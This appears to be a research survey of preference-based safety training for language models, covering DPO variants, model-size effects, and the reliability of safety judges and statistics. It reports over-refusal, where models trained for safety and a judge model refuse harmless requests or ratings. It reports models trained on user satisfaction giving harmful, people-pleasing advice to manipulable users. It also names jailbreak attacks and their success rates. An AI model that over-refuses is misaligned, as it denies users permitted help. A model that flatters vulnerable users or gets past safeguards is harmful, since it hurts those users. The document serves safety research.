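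Training on BeaverTails-V helped the older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, but harmed the newer one, Qwen3-VL-4B. LLaVA, the weakest of the three models that the researchers trained, started at 92.3% and improved by 14.1 points. Qwen started 15 points ahead of LLaVA and finished 8 points behind it. The paper's discussion gives the loss from BeaverTails-V as only 1.5 points, but in the detailed results that figure is for SPA-VL.

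Two other benchmarks of hazards in images showed the same reversal. On SIUO, training on BeaverTails-V raised the share of safe answers from 34% to 58% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but lowered it from 69% to 56% for Qwen3-VL-4B. On MSSBench, the share rose from 66% to 73% for the older model and fell from 77% to 72% for the newer one.

Wen and colleagues call this a preference ceiling. DPO pulls a model towards the chosen responses in a fixed dataset, and if the model can already write better ones, the training makes it worse. Without any training, Qwen3-VL-4B missed only 16.7% of the hazards when its prompt included a written safety policy, so it did have unused ability.

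In Qwen3-VL-4B, 56% of the tokens whose probabilities DPO changed most were punctuation, which suggests that the model learned the format of the chosen responses more than their reasoning about hazards.

The model that got worse was the smaller one, so this result isn't evidence that larger models gain less. That model was also from a newer generation, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of capability either. Without DPO training, larger Qwen3-VL models missed fewer hazards, with miss rates of 67.5% at 4 billion parameters, 52.5% at 8 billion and 51.0% at 32 billion. If the explanation is right, a team that reuses an old preference dataset on increasingly strong models should expect smaller gains and eventually losses. Testing that prediction would require DPO runs at all three sizes.

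The loss also concerns the ability to notice hidden hazards, which takes reasoning about consequences. Refusing an openly harmful request mostly takes recognising what the user wants. DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B cut failures by 38.9 points on questions rewritten to make the harmful intent explicit, almost three times the gain on the original questions. Preference data can therefore still help with openly harmful requests when it has stopped helping with subtler ones.

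Qwen3-VL-4B could still learn to notice hazards. Wen and colleagues developed a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes its own responses and gets extra credit for words that the safety policy would have made more likely. After this training, the model missed only 5.7% of the hazards. Part of that gain may come from the training data, which included 1,583 examples produced by the same process as the benchmark.

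### The cost in refused harmless requests

Llama 3.1 70B, the largest Llama in the Egida experiment, became the safest of the four models, but it also began to refuse harmless requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues measured these refusals with OR-Bench, a large set of safe prompts that look harmful, and with a harder subset of about a thousand prompts. The 70B model's refusal rates rose sharply after about 2,000 training pairs and passed 20% on both sets as the training data approached 4,000 pairs. Rates for the other three models stayed fairly stable.

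All four models scored about the same before and after DPO on tests with fixed answer options, so those tests didn't reveal the problem. On a test where models write their own answers, however, Llama 3.1 70B did much worse after training. The researchers think the new refusals may explain the drop, though a change of style could also lower the score, because the test counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer.

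Model size alone does not explain over-refusal. Both Llama models developed it, the larger one with far less training data, but Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest Qwen model tested, did not. To check what happens with more data, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 72B on much bigger sets, made by adding prompts from other sources to Egida. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in the full OR-Bench set and 70% of those in the harder subset. Qwen 2.5 72B's refusal rate remained stable even with 100,000 examples.

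The Llama models' quick safety gains and their over-refusal may have the same cause. If DPO makes refusal more likely in general, a model that responds strongly to the training will refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues similarly conclude that the model families most responsive to safety training are also the most likely to over-refuse.

Deniz and colleagues found a related pattern in released models. Those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests, with a moderate correlation of −0.39. However, larger models usually answered more harmless requests than smaller ones from the same family. These findings are compatible with the Egida results, because a large model can be good at telling harmless requests from harmful ones at release and then lose some of that skill during further one-sided safety training.

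### Size effects that reverse with the setting

Larger models can be safer than smaller ones in one situation and less safe in another after the same kind of training. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how well existing safety training survives when harmful answers can earn a high reward. They trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on the models' own responses. A judge model rewarded each response according to how satisfied a simulated user would be.

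Half of the users were "gameable", which means that harmful answers could please them. In one example, an aspiring model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin and is clearly hoping for encouragement. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each chat model treated such users than other users, and compared this difference with the chat model's size. In the table, +1 would mean that larger models always behaved worse, and −1 that they always behaved better:

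| Setting | Correlation between size and harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| A therapy chatbot discusses users' problems | −0.84 |
| A general chatbot gives advice on risky behaviour | +0.81 |
| A chatbot discusses politics | +0.72 |

The first two settings are quite similar, so the researchers changed the second one in stages to find what caused the reversal. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between larger size and worse behaviour. The pattern came close to the therapy setting's only after they also described the user's vulnerability in the prompt and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem better at acting on explicit signs that they should be careful, but also better at inferring from a user's tone what the user wants to hear.

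In the therapy setting, the benefit of size depended on earlier safety training. Eshuijs and colleagues repeated the experiment with two 7-billion-parameter base models, which hadn't been through the developers' instruction and safety training. The base models behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no harmful behaviour.

Testing the models before training would not have shown which ones were at risk. The Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated the two groups of users the same at the start. By the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model behaved worse than the two smaller models, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models remained much safer. Most standard safety benchmarks didn't predict the outcome either.

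This experiment didn't use preference pairs, and it rewarded user satisfaction instead of safety. Safe answers could earn high rewards too, even from gameable users. The results therefore don't show that DPO's benefits reverse with size, but they do show that a trend across model sizes in one test environment can reverse in a similar-looking one.

### Why comparisons of size can disagree

Some of these disagreements come from how much room each model has to improve. For example, if training lowers a small model's harmful response rate from 60% to 20% and a large model's from 9% to 3%, the small model's rate falls by 40 points and the large model's by only 6. Yet both rates fall by two thirds, and the large model is safer both before and after training. A paper's conclusion about size can therefore depend on which of these comparisons it reports. When a model's harmful response rate starts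 close to zero, as it did for the original releases in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, the benchmark can't show much improvement.

Greater capability can also raise or lower a model's safety score. A more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised request as harmful, but it is also better at understanding the request and giving an answer that a judge would count as real help. A weak model's confused reply to a coded request may count as safe, but a confused reply in a language the model writes badly can count as a failure, as it did in the Swahili tests by Qin and colleagues. The effect of size therefore depends partly on how an evaluation scores answers that are neither useful nor refusals.

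Training settings make it hard to compare model sizes fairly. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues changed the learning rate and batch size for larger models, so those settings may explain some of the differences they found. Kumar and colleagues used the same settings at every size, but a learning rate that suits a model with 1.7 billion parameters may be too low or too high for one with 8 billion. It would be fairer to search for good settings with the same effort at each size, using held-out data, and then compare the best runs, but none of these studies did this.

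None of them trained a model with more than 72 billion parameters either. At 70 billion and above, the evidence from controlled DPO training comes from two models trained with the same recipe, and only one of them came to refuse many harmless requests. Two models from different families can't establish a trend, so it is uncertain whether a larger model trained on the same preference pairs would gain more or less safety, or refuse more harmless requests.

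## Two recipes tested across several dimensions

Most of the experiments so far changed one part of a recipe at a time. Two methods from 2026, Staged-Competence and ShaPO, were tested under a wider range of conditions. Both made several models much safer than plain DPO did on harmful prompts from outside the training data. Staged-Competence was tested with repeated runs and a second training set, but only with the DPO loss. ShaPO works with several losses, but on the model studied in detail, most of its advantage over DPO comes from the loss it builds on. Neither method has results with online data.

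### How Staged-Competence orders the pairs

Kumar and colleagues compared plain DPO with a curriculum called Staged-Competence. The curriculum uses the same loss and preference pairs as DPO, but it presents the pairs in a different order and updates the reference model during training.

The researchers first score how difficult each pair is for the model they are about to train. The model writes its own answer $\hat y$ to the prompt, and a small sentence encoder turns that answer and the pair's two responses into vectors. The score is

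$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_w})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_l})$$

where each cosine measures how similar two texts are, with 1 as the maximum. Suppose an unsafe model answers the burglary prompt with instructions. Its answer might have a similarity of 0.8 to the rejected instructions and 0.4 to the refusal, so the score is −0.4 and the pair counts as hard. A pair is easy when the model's own answer is already closer to the safe response.

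The encoder measures general similarity in meaning and processes only the first 256 tokens. A safe response that discusses the topic at length may therefore score as easier than a one-line refusal, even if both are equally safe.

The researchers then sort all the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three equal groups, one for each stage of training. They train the model on each group for five passes (four for Yi-1.5-9B, whose answers got slightly worse with five). Each stage covers a third of the pairs, so three stages of five passes together take as many updates as five passes of plain DPO.

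Within a stage, the pool of available pairs grows. After a share $t/T$ of the stage's steps, training can draw on the easiest fraction

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2},\qquad c_0=0.01$$

of the group. The pool starts with the easiest 1%, reaches half the group after a quarter of the stage, and includes every pair only at the end.

This schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. If training draws pairs evenly from the pool, a pair at rank $d$, where 0 is the easiest in its group and 1 the hardest, comes up about

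$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d)$$

times as often as the average pair. Over five passes, the model sees the easiest pairs about ten times each and those near the end of the ranking less than once. The curriculum therefore mostly skips the hardest pairs in each group, as well as delaying them.

Between stages, the current policy becomes the new reference model, as in iterative DPO. In plain DPO, training on easy pairs can also widen the log-ratio gaps of similar hard pairs, which reduces the hard pairs' influence on the model. Updating the reference resets those gaps, so earlier training doesn't reduce the influence of the next group of pairs.

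### Fewer harmful answers

Kumar and colleagues compared the full method with plain DPO on their three main models, using three random seeds, and also tested parts of the curriculum separately. The table gives the average harmful response rate on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
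| Fixed order from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Stages and reference updates, random order within stages | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Growing pool, without stages | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Staged-Competence had the lowest rate on all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the differences from plain DPO are several times larger than the variation between seeds. Kumar and colleagues report somewhat larger reductions in an ICML abstract (16% for harmful responses and 20% for attacks) than in the three-seed version (13.6 and 16.5 points).

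The growing pool alone lowered the mean rate by almost 10 points, while the stages and reference updates lowered it by 4.5. The full method lowered it by close to the sum of the two. On Qwen3-8B, most of the gain came from the pool.

These comparisons don't show that the easy-to-hard order itself helps. The growing pool also reduces the influence of the hardest pairs, which could help if many of them are mislabelled or unusual. A run that drew each pair equally often, in random order, would separate these explanations, as would one that began with the hard pairs, but the paper reports neither.

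Staged-Competence may also train the models harder. The log-probability gap between safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times the gap under plain DPO. All methods used the same learning rate and $\beta$, so it is unclear how much of the improvement plain DPO could have matched with stronger settings. But training on the growing pool worked well without any reference updates, so those updates can't explain the whole gain.

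When the models were trained harder, over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or below about 1%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 1 to 3 points compared with plain DPO.

The share of held-out pairs that the models ranked correctly rose by only 1 to 3 points, so this measure again missed most of the difference in safety.

### Attacks and rare kinds of harm

Averaged over five attacks and the three models, attack success fell from 37.4% with plain DPO to 20.9%. The size of the drop depended on the attack:

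| Model | Prefill attack | GCG attack | Mean of three adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% → 29.1% | 23.6% → 10.4% | 34% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% → 23.5% | 31.6% → 13.4% | 49% → 40% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% → 15.3% | 16.4% → 2.7% | 34% → 9% |

The last column, derived from the five-attack averages, combines BEAST, PAIR and a random search. BEAST builds a harmful suffix token by token, PAIR uses another language model to keep rewriting the request, and the random search tries changes to a suffix and keeps those that work. All three adapt to the model under attack, whereas for GCG the researchers reused suffixes they had computed on the original models, with safeguards intact.

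On Qwen3-8B, prefill attacks succeeded less than half as often after the curriculum, but the adaptive attacks still worked about 40% of the time. An attacker who can keep querying the model would therefore succeed more often than one would expect from the prefill and GCG results. The adaptive attack results are less precise because they come from only 40 harmful requests, compared with about 400 for each of the other attacks.

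Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, the curriculum also lowered the average log-probability per token by 9.0, compared with 3.3 for plain DPO. Its protection therefore extends further into the response, which probably explains some of the improvement against prefill attacks.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the method helped most with kinds of harm that were rare in the training data. For categories that each made up less than 5% of training prompts, the harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. For the others, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. The drop in percentage points was almost twice as large for the rare categories, but they started from a higher rate, and both rates fell by about three quarters. The curriculum therefore seems to have reduced harm fairly evenly across the two groups.

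Individual categories varied more. The rate fell from 36.2% to 4.5% for fraud and from 24.2% to 3.8% for malware, although both categories were rare in training. It remained higher for political campaigning (15.0%, down from 43.5%) and unqualified professional advice (18.7%, down from 42.3%).

### Staged-Competence with other data and losses

On BeaverTails, the benefit of the curriculum depended strongly on the model. It lowered Qwen3-8B's average harmful response rate from 58.5% with plain DPO to 23.2%, but Llama-3-8B's only from 72.2% to 65.6%. Llama-3-8B was far safer after plain DPO on the cleaned pairs (22.2%) than after the curriculum on BeaverTails, so a better training order didn't make up for less suitable data. All of these results come from single runs.

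The method can also need less data than plain DPO. With 75% of the cleaned pairs, it made both Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B safer than plain DPO did with all of them. With 50%, Llama-3-8B was still safer, but Qwen3-8B was less safe, with an average rate of 46% against 33% for plain DPO. These results also come from single runs.

The curriculum also did better than plain DPO at all three Qwen3 sizes. The original models, with their safeguards intact, had little room to improve. The largest change was on SORRY-Bench, where Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 6.7% to 3.8%.

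Kumar and colleagues say that Staged-Competence doesn't depend on the loss and can extend to other DPO variants. The algorithm allows this, since a team could replace the DPO loss without changing anything else. But the paper has no experiments with IPO or any other alternative to the DPO loss, even in the appendices.

Staged-Competence might well give a different result with IPO. Its success with DPO came with much wider margins, whereas IPO's target would limit the gaps within each stage. But the reference updates would let the gaps grow again, so the outcome is hard to predict without a test.

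The paper has no online experiment either, and using online data would require changes to the method. The difficulty score is based on one answer that the model writes before training, so it would go out of date as the model changed. The score would also be less informative if the model had written both responses in a pair, because which pairs count as hard could depend on chance similarities between its own answers.

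### ShaPO and worst-case changes to the parameters

ShaPO, short for sharpness-aware preference optimisation, changes how the model learns from a pair. Yang and colleagues argue that safety training is fragile partly because small changes to a model's parameters can undo it. They therefore train the model to keep its preference for safe responses even after a harmful change to some of those parameters:

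$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon_S\rVert\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon_S)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is a preference loss such as DPO, $\epsilon_S$ is a change to a set $S$ of safety-related parameters, and $\rho$ limits its size. For a small $\rho$, the inner maximum is roughly

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla_S\mathcal{L}(\theta)\rVert+\frac{\rho^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H_S)$$

where $\nabla_S\mathcal{L}$ is the slope of the loss with respect to those parameters and $\lambda_{\max}(H_S)$ its greatest curvature. Training thus favours parameters around which the loss is flat.

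To choose the neurons, the researchers train a linear classifier to tell safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal state in its last layer. They then select the 1% of neurons whose output vectors point most strongly along the classifier's direction. By their measure, changes to fewer than 0.5% of the neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case increase in the loss.

At every fifth training step, the researchers compute which small change to the selected parameters would raise the loss fastest, and apply it temporarily. They then compute the gradient for the altered model and use it to update the original one. The other steps are ordinary preference training. On LLaMA-3-8B, the token-level version of the method took 89 minutes, compared with 46 for DPO.

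The token-level version, ShaPO-T, uses a loss based on the probabilities of the two responses. The reward-level version, ShaPO-R, also replaces the dataset's either-or labels with probabilities from a reward model. In the experiment that compared DPO and IPO, the average shares of harmful answers on the four outside test sets were:

| Training | Pythia-2.8B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
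|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.21% | 8.58% | 22.85% | 14.39% |
| Dr.DPO | 23.90% | 1.20% | 2.09% | 1.05% |
| ShaPO-T | 7.71% | 0.59% | 1.37% | 0.42% |
| ShaPO-R | 6.91% | 0.99% | 0.70% | 0.55% |

ShaPO was far safer than DPO on all four models, but on three of them it led Dr.DPO, the strongest existing loss, by about a point or less.

### How much the parameter changes contribute

An ablation, which adds or removes parts of a method one at a time, shows where the improvement comes from. Yang and colleagues ran it on LLaMA-3-8B. The table gives average rates on the outside prompts according to two safety judges, MD-Judge and a model from NVIDIA:

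| Training | MD-Judge | NVIDIA judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.78% | 16.91% |
| DPO, changes to random neurons | 28.56% | 16.87% |
| DPO, changes to all parameters | 26.83% | 15.12% |
| DPO, changes to selected neurons | 26.31% | 14.12% |
| DPO with reward-model labels | 17.33% | 7.02% |
| The same, with changes to selected neurons | 15.98% | 6.26% |
| Dr.DPO | 3.72% | 0.45% |
| Dr.DPO with reward-model labels | 2.25% | 0.35% |
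| The same, with changes to selected neurons | 1.30% | 0.09% |

With the DPO loss, training against changes to the selected neurons lowered MD-Judge's rate by 2.5 points, while switching from DPO to Dr.DPO lowered it by 25 points.

The final row is the version of ShaPO-R in the main results. Of its 27.5-point improvement over DPO, Dr.DPO contributed 25.1 points, reward-model labels 1.5 and the parameter changes 1.0. The main ShaPO-T result probably also builds on Dr.DPO. It can't come from plain DPO, because the ablation lists ShaPO-T with plain DPO at 26.31% and 14.12%.

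Changing random neurons made almost no difference, which suggests that the classifier does find relevant parameters. But changing only the selected neurons scored just half a point higher than changing the whole model according to one judge, and one point higher according to the other. On prompts from the training source, changing the whole model worked slightly better. Without repeated runs, these smaller differences could be due to chance.

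Although the drops in the last two rows are small in percentage points, the parameter changes removed about two fifths of the remaining harmful answers that MD-Judge found. ShaPO had a much larger lead on Pythia-2.8B, where 7.71% of ShaPO-T's answers were harmful, compared with 23.90% of Dr.DPO's. If both used the Dr.DPO loss, this is the best evidence that the parameter changes help, but the paper has no ablation on that model.

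Yang and colleagues also found that the greatest curvature of the loss on LLaMA-3-8B was 15.0 after DPO, 9.5 after Dr.DPO and 6.2 after ShaPO-T, so the safer models did have flatter losses. However, the DPO loss becomes flatter whenever the log-ratio gap widens. With $\beta=0.1$, its curvature with respect to the gap is nearly 40 times smaller at a gap of 50 than at 0. ShaPO produced some of the widest margins during training, so the flatness may partly be a result of harder training rather than a separate cause of safety.

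The researchers derive a bound that links a flatter loss to better performance on new examples, but it covers only examples from the same source as the training data. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether safety gains carry over to unfamiliar kinds of harm.

ShaPO has better evidence across training losses than Staged-Competence. On the two smallest models, adding ShaPO to DPO and several DPO variants raised the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses. ShaPO-R also held up best when the researchers reversed up to 40% of the training labels. That test favours ShaPO-R, because its reward model had learned from PKU-SafeRLHF labels that had not been deliberately reversed.

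All of ShaPO's training runs used one dataset, and over-refusal could account for part of its low rates, as it could for Dr.DPO's.

### Training refusals directly with DOOR

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, replace the DPO loss with two separate goals. Their method, DOOR, trains the model to write a refusal and, independently, to make the harmful response less likely:

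$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DOOR}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x,\,y_{l,<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Like the recovery training by Qi and colleagues, the first term uses examples in which a refusal follows the opening tokens of a harmful answer. Unlike DPO, DOOR keeps raising the probability of a refusal even when the gap is wide, which also works against likelihood displacement.

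A variant, W-DOOR, gives more weight to tokens that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing the probabilities that a DPO-trained model and the reference model assign to each token. Both methods also train on ordinary helpful answers to preserve the model's abilities.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with training requests from SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI. The attack success rates for Llama-3-8B were:

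| Training | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

AutoDAN generates adversarial text that reads more naturally than GCG's. Both attacks used requests from HarmBench, which was not part of the training data. In the multi-turn attack, the conversation moves gradually from harmless topics to a harmful request.

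All four versions were trained on examples with harmful openings. Most of the improvement against prefill attacks came from combining those examples with direct training on refusals, since simple fine-tuning reached 7.1%. DPO benefited less from the same kind of example. The two-part loss helped more clearly against GCG and AutoDAN. Every version remained weak against multi-turn attacks.

Zhao and colleagues report XSTest refusal rates of 40% to 46% for all five versions of Llama-3-8B, including the untrained one. These rates are hard to interpret because they may include refusals of unsafe prompts, which make up 44% of XSTest.

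### Correcting the pairs with SafeDPO

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, keep the DPO loss but use safety labels to correct preferences that reward helpfulness. Besides swapping any pair that prefers an unsafe response to a safe one, they drop pairs with two unsafe responses. When one response is safe and the other isn't, they also subtract a margin $\Delta$ inside the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(\beta h-\Delta)$$

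where $h$ is the log-ratio gap. They prove that the margin leaves the best possible policy unchanged, because that policy never gives unsafe responses anyway. In practice, it makes training much stronger. With their settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=10$, a pair with a gap of 50 still has 99% of its maximum pull on the parameters, compared with 0.7% under plain DPO.

Some of SafeDPO's gain may come from its margin. When Kim and colleagues added the same margin to plain DPO trained on harmlessness labels, the share of harmless answers rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. SafeDPO also did well without the margin, so correcting the preference pairs helps too.

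After SafeDPO training, five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters gave harmless answers 95.5% to 97.9% of the time, with no clear trend by size. The test prompts came from the training dataset. Plain DPO was run at only one size, so we can't tell whether SafeDPO's advantage over it changes with model size.

The main outside test was XSTest. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to its 200 unsafe prompts, while DPO trained on harmlessness labels gave harmful answers to 18.5% of them. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 4% for DPO.

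Kim and colleagues say their approach also works with other losses, but leave IPO to future work. *BSO* shows that SafeDPO's loss belongs to a larger family and tests another member on models of 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. This alternative produced safer and more helpful answers than SafeDPO. *BSO* used the same training dataset, so it extends the evidence to other models and losses but not to other harm data.

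### Tested and untested dimensions

The table separates tests on new harmful prompts from training on another set of preference pairs, because a method can do well on one and not the other. None of the four methods has results from training on responses that the model generates as it learns. DOOR uses responses generated by language models, but collects them before training begins.

| Method | New harmful prompts | Another training set | Other models | Other losses | Online data |
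|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged-Competence | Three benchmarks and five attacks | BeaverTails, two models, single runs | Three families at 8–9B; Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B and 8B | **Untested** | **Untested** |
| ShaPO | Four outside sets | **Untested** | Four models, 2.8B to 8B | DPO and several variants | **Untested** |
| DOOR and W-DOOR | HarmBench, with two attacks | **Untested** | Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B | **Untested** (the method is itself a new loss) | **Untested** |
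| SafeDPO | XSTest's unsafe prompts | **Untested** | Five models, 1.5B to 13B; two more in *BSO* | Related loss in *BSO*; IPO **untested** | **Untested** |

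## What a robustness check can and cannot show

A robustness check compares harmful response rates across training runs, so its results depend on how well researchers measure harm and which runs they compare. The rates measured by different safety judges can differ by more than the whole effect of training, and using only a few hundred prompts or a single run can leave the results very uncertain. With 38 well-chosen runs, a team could still find out which parts of a training recipe depend on one another. But passing every test does not rule out worse behaviour under attack or in situations the tests don't cover.

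### When safety judges disagree

Yang and colleagues had two judge models label the answers in their comparison of loss functions. On HarmBench, MD-Judge labeled 87.5% of the untrained LLaMA-3-8B's answers harmful, while NVIDIA's judge labeled 23.5% harmful, so the two judges must have disagreed on at least 64% of the answers.

They also disagreed about whether training had helped:

| Training | MD-Judge | NVIDIA judge |
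|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 23.5% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 28.5% |
| IPO | 33.5% | 17.5% |
| Dr.DPO | 2.0% | 0.0% |

On HarmBench, DPO cut the rate of harmful answers by more than half when MD-Judge scored them but raised it by 5 points when NVIDIA's judge did. All the HarmBench rates are multiples of 0.5%, which suggests the test used about 200 prompts, so the 5-point rise could be chance. On the other three outside test sets, DPO lowered the rate under both judges. Dr.DPO did far better than DPO on all four sets, also under both judges.

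One possible reason is that the untrained model is a base model, which hasn't learned to answer like an assistant. It may ramble or repeat the request without giving usable help, and the judges may disagree on how to rate such text. Human labels for a sample of these answers would show which judge was more accurate.

The judge's instructions also affect the measured rate of harmful responses. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. With each version, the judge labeled the same set of answers, which six models had given to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's harmful response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure moved it by up to 20 percentage points.

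The least safe and the safest of the six models kept their ranks under almost every version of the judge's instructions, but models in the middle often swapped. The judge's verdicts varied most on copyright requests, by almost 40 points, and didn't vary at all on harassment. A paper that names its judge but leaves out the instructions therefore omits something that can affect the measured results as much as the training method does.

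How much LLM judges disagree also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), their verdicts were generally closer on violence than on advice in regulated fields. Claude Haiku marked most of that advice as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

Comparisons between two conditions can be steadier across judges than the rates themselves. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared the answers models gave when told to reply in English with those they gave when told to use the language of a retrieved page. Switching from English raised the share of harmful answers from 50.3% to 57.4% with GPT-4o as the judge, and from 48.7% to 54.1% with GPT-5.5. Both judges found increases in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo and a decrease in Swahili. Scoring saved answers with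 a second judge needs no new training, so any robustness check can include it.

### What agreement with people leaves uncertain

Researchers usually justify using an automated judge by reporting how often its labels match human labels. Agreement was 77.67% for Llama-Guard-3-8B in the Egida study and 93.0% for GPT-4o-mini in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

The studies used different answers and procedures, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o-mini is the better judge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues compared their judge with individual raters and left out ratings of "uncertain", which probably removed many of the hardest cases. Kumar and colleagues compared their judge with the label two annotators agreed on after settling their disagreements.

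Raw agreement also depends on how common harm is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports 1,535 harmful responses among 41,944. A judge that called all of them safe would be right 96.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A judge that labels every answer safe gets a kappa of 0, and one that always matches the human labels gets 1. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, people labelled 112 of 200 answers unsafe and the judge labelled 100 unsafe. Chance agreement was therefore 50%, and kappa was 0.86.

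*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) had people check 185 answers to harmful requests. The main judge agreed with them on 178 (96%), but its kappa was only 0.78 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.91). The published error counts and kappa imply that people labelled only 15 answers harmful, while the judge labelled 20. With so few harmful answers, the check gives limited evidence of the judge's accuracy on the cases that matter most.

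GPT-4o-mini's mistakes went the other way. People confirmed 99 of the 100 answers that it called unsafe but found harm in 13 of the 100 that it called safe. If the same error rates applied to a trained model with a measured harmful response rate of 10%, its true rate would be more than twice as high:

$$0.10\times0.99+0.90\times0.13\approx0.22$$

The real error is probably smaller for a well-trained model, because plain refusals are easy to label and the sample included answers from untrained models. But even a judge with 93% agreement could miss a large share of the remaining harm.

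Kumar and colleagues argue that these errors make their reported improvement conservative. That follows if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from every model. If instead the same share of its "safe" verdicts is wrong for every model, the true improvement is slightly smaller than reported. Separate human checks for each training method would settle this.

A judge that works well in one study may also do worse in another. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-Guard-3-8B, the Egida judge, agreed only weakly with two judges of about 70 billion parameters (kappas of 0.24 and 0.28). The two large judges agreed closely with each other (0.80), although they could make the same mistakes.

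*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,642 human-labelled answers from four models, which were responding to plain requests and to four kinds of attack. Changes in model, attack and topic often brought the judges' accuracy close to chance. This collection was harder than an ordinary benchmark because it contained only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. Still, preference training also changes how a model writes, so a judge may make different mistakes on the model's answers before and after training.

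Sometimes a judge gives no verdict. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that Claude, which scored one of its tests, refused to rate answers to two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer was. These refusals had reduced the sample from six questions to four in eight earlier reports without anyone noticing. Researchers should therefore report the number of missing verdicts as well as the final rate.

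### Uncertainty from prompts and from training runs

Even a perfect judge sees only a sample of possible requests. If a model answers 10 of 100 harmful prompts harmfully, its rate on all similar prompts could plausibly lie between 5.5% and 17.4%. This is the 95% Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ prompts is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

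With 40 harmful answers in 400 prompts, the interval narrows to between 7.4% and 13.3%. Quadrupling the number of prompts roughly halves the interval's width. If a model gives no harmful answers in 100 prompts, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3.7%.

The Manacá team first used 16 harmful prompts, too few to distinguish a safety rate of 93.8% from one of 75%. It later used 218, and its final model refused 97.2% of them (confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%).

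These formulas treat the prompts as independent. Egida has 61,830 prompts, but they are versions of only 2,949 requests. If a model has learned to refuse one request, it will probably refuse many of its disguised versions. An interval calculated this way would be far too narrow. A better calculation would resample the original requests, each with all its versions.

When two models answer the same prompts, a paired test such as McNemar's uses only the prompts on which their results differ. Suppose one model gives 10 harmful answers in 100 and another gives 20. If the first model's 10 failures are all among the second model's 20, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.002$). If the failures don't overlap at all, the evidence for a difference is much weaker ($p=0.10$). Models with equal rates can also behave differently. The final Manacá model and a rival each refused 17 of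 184 harmless requests, but they refused none of the same ones.

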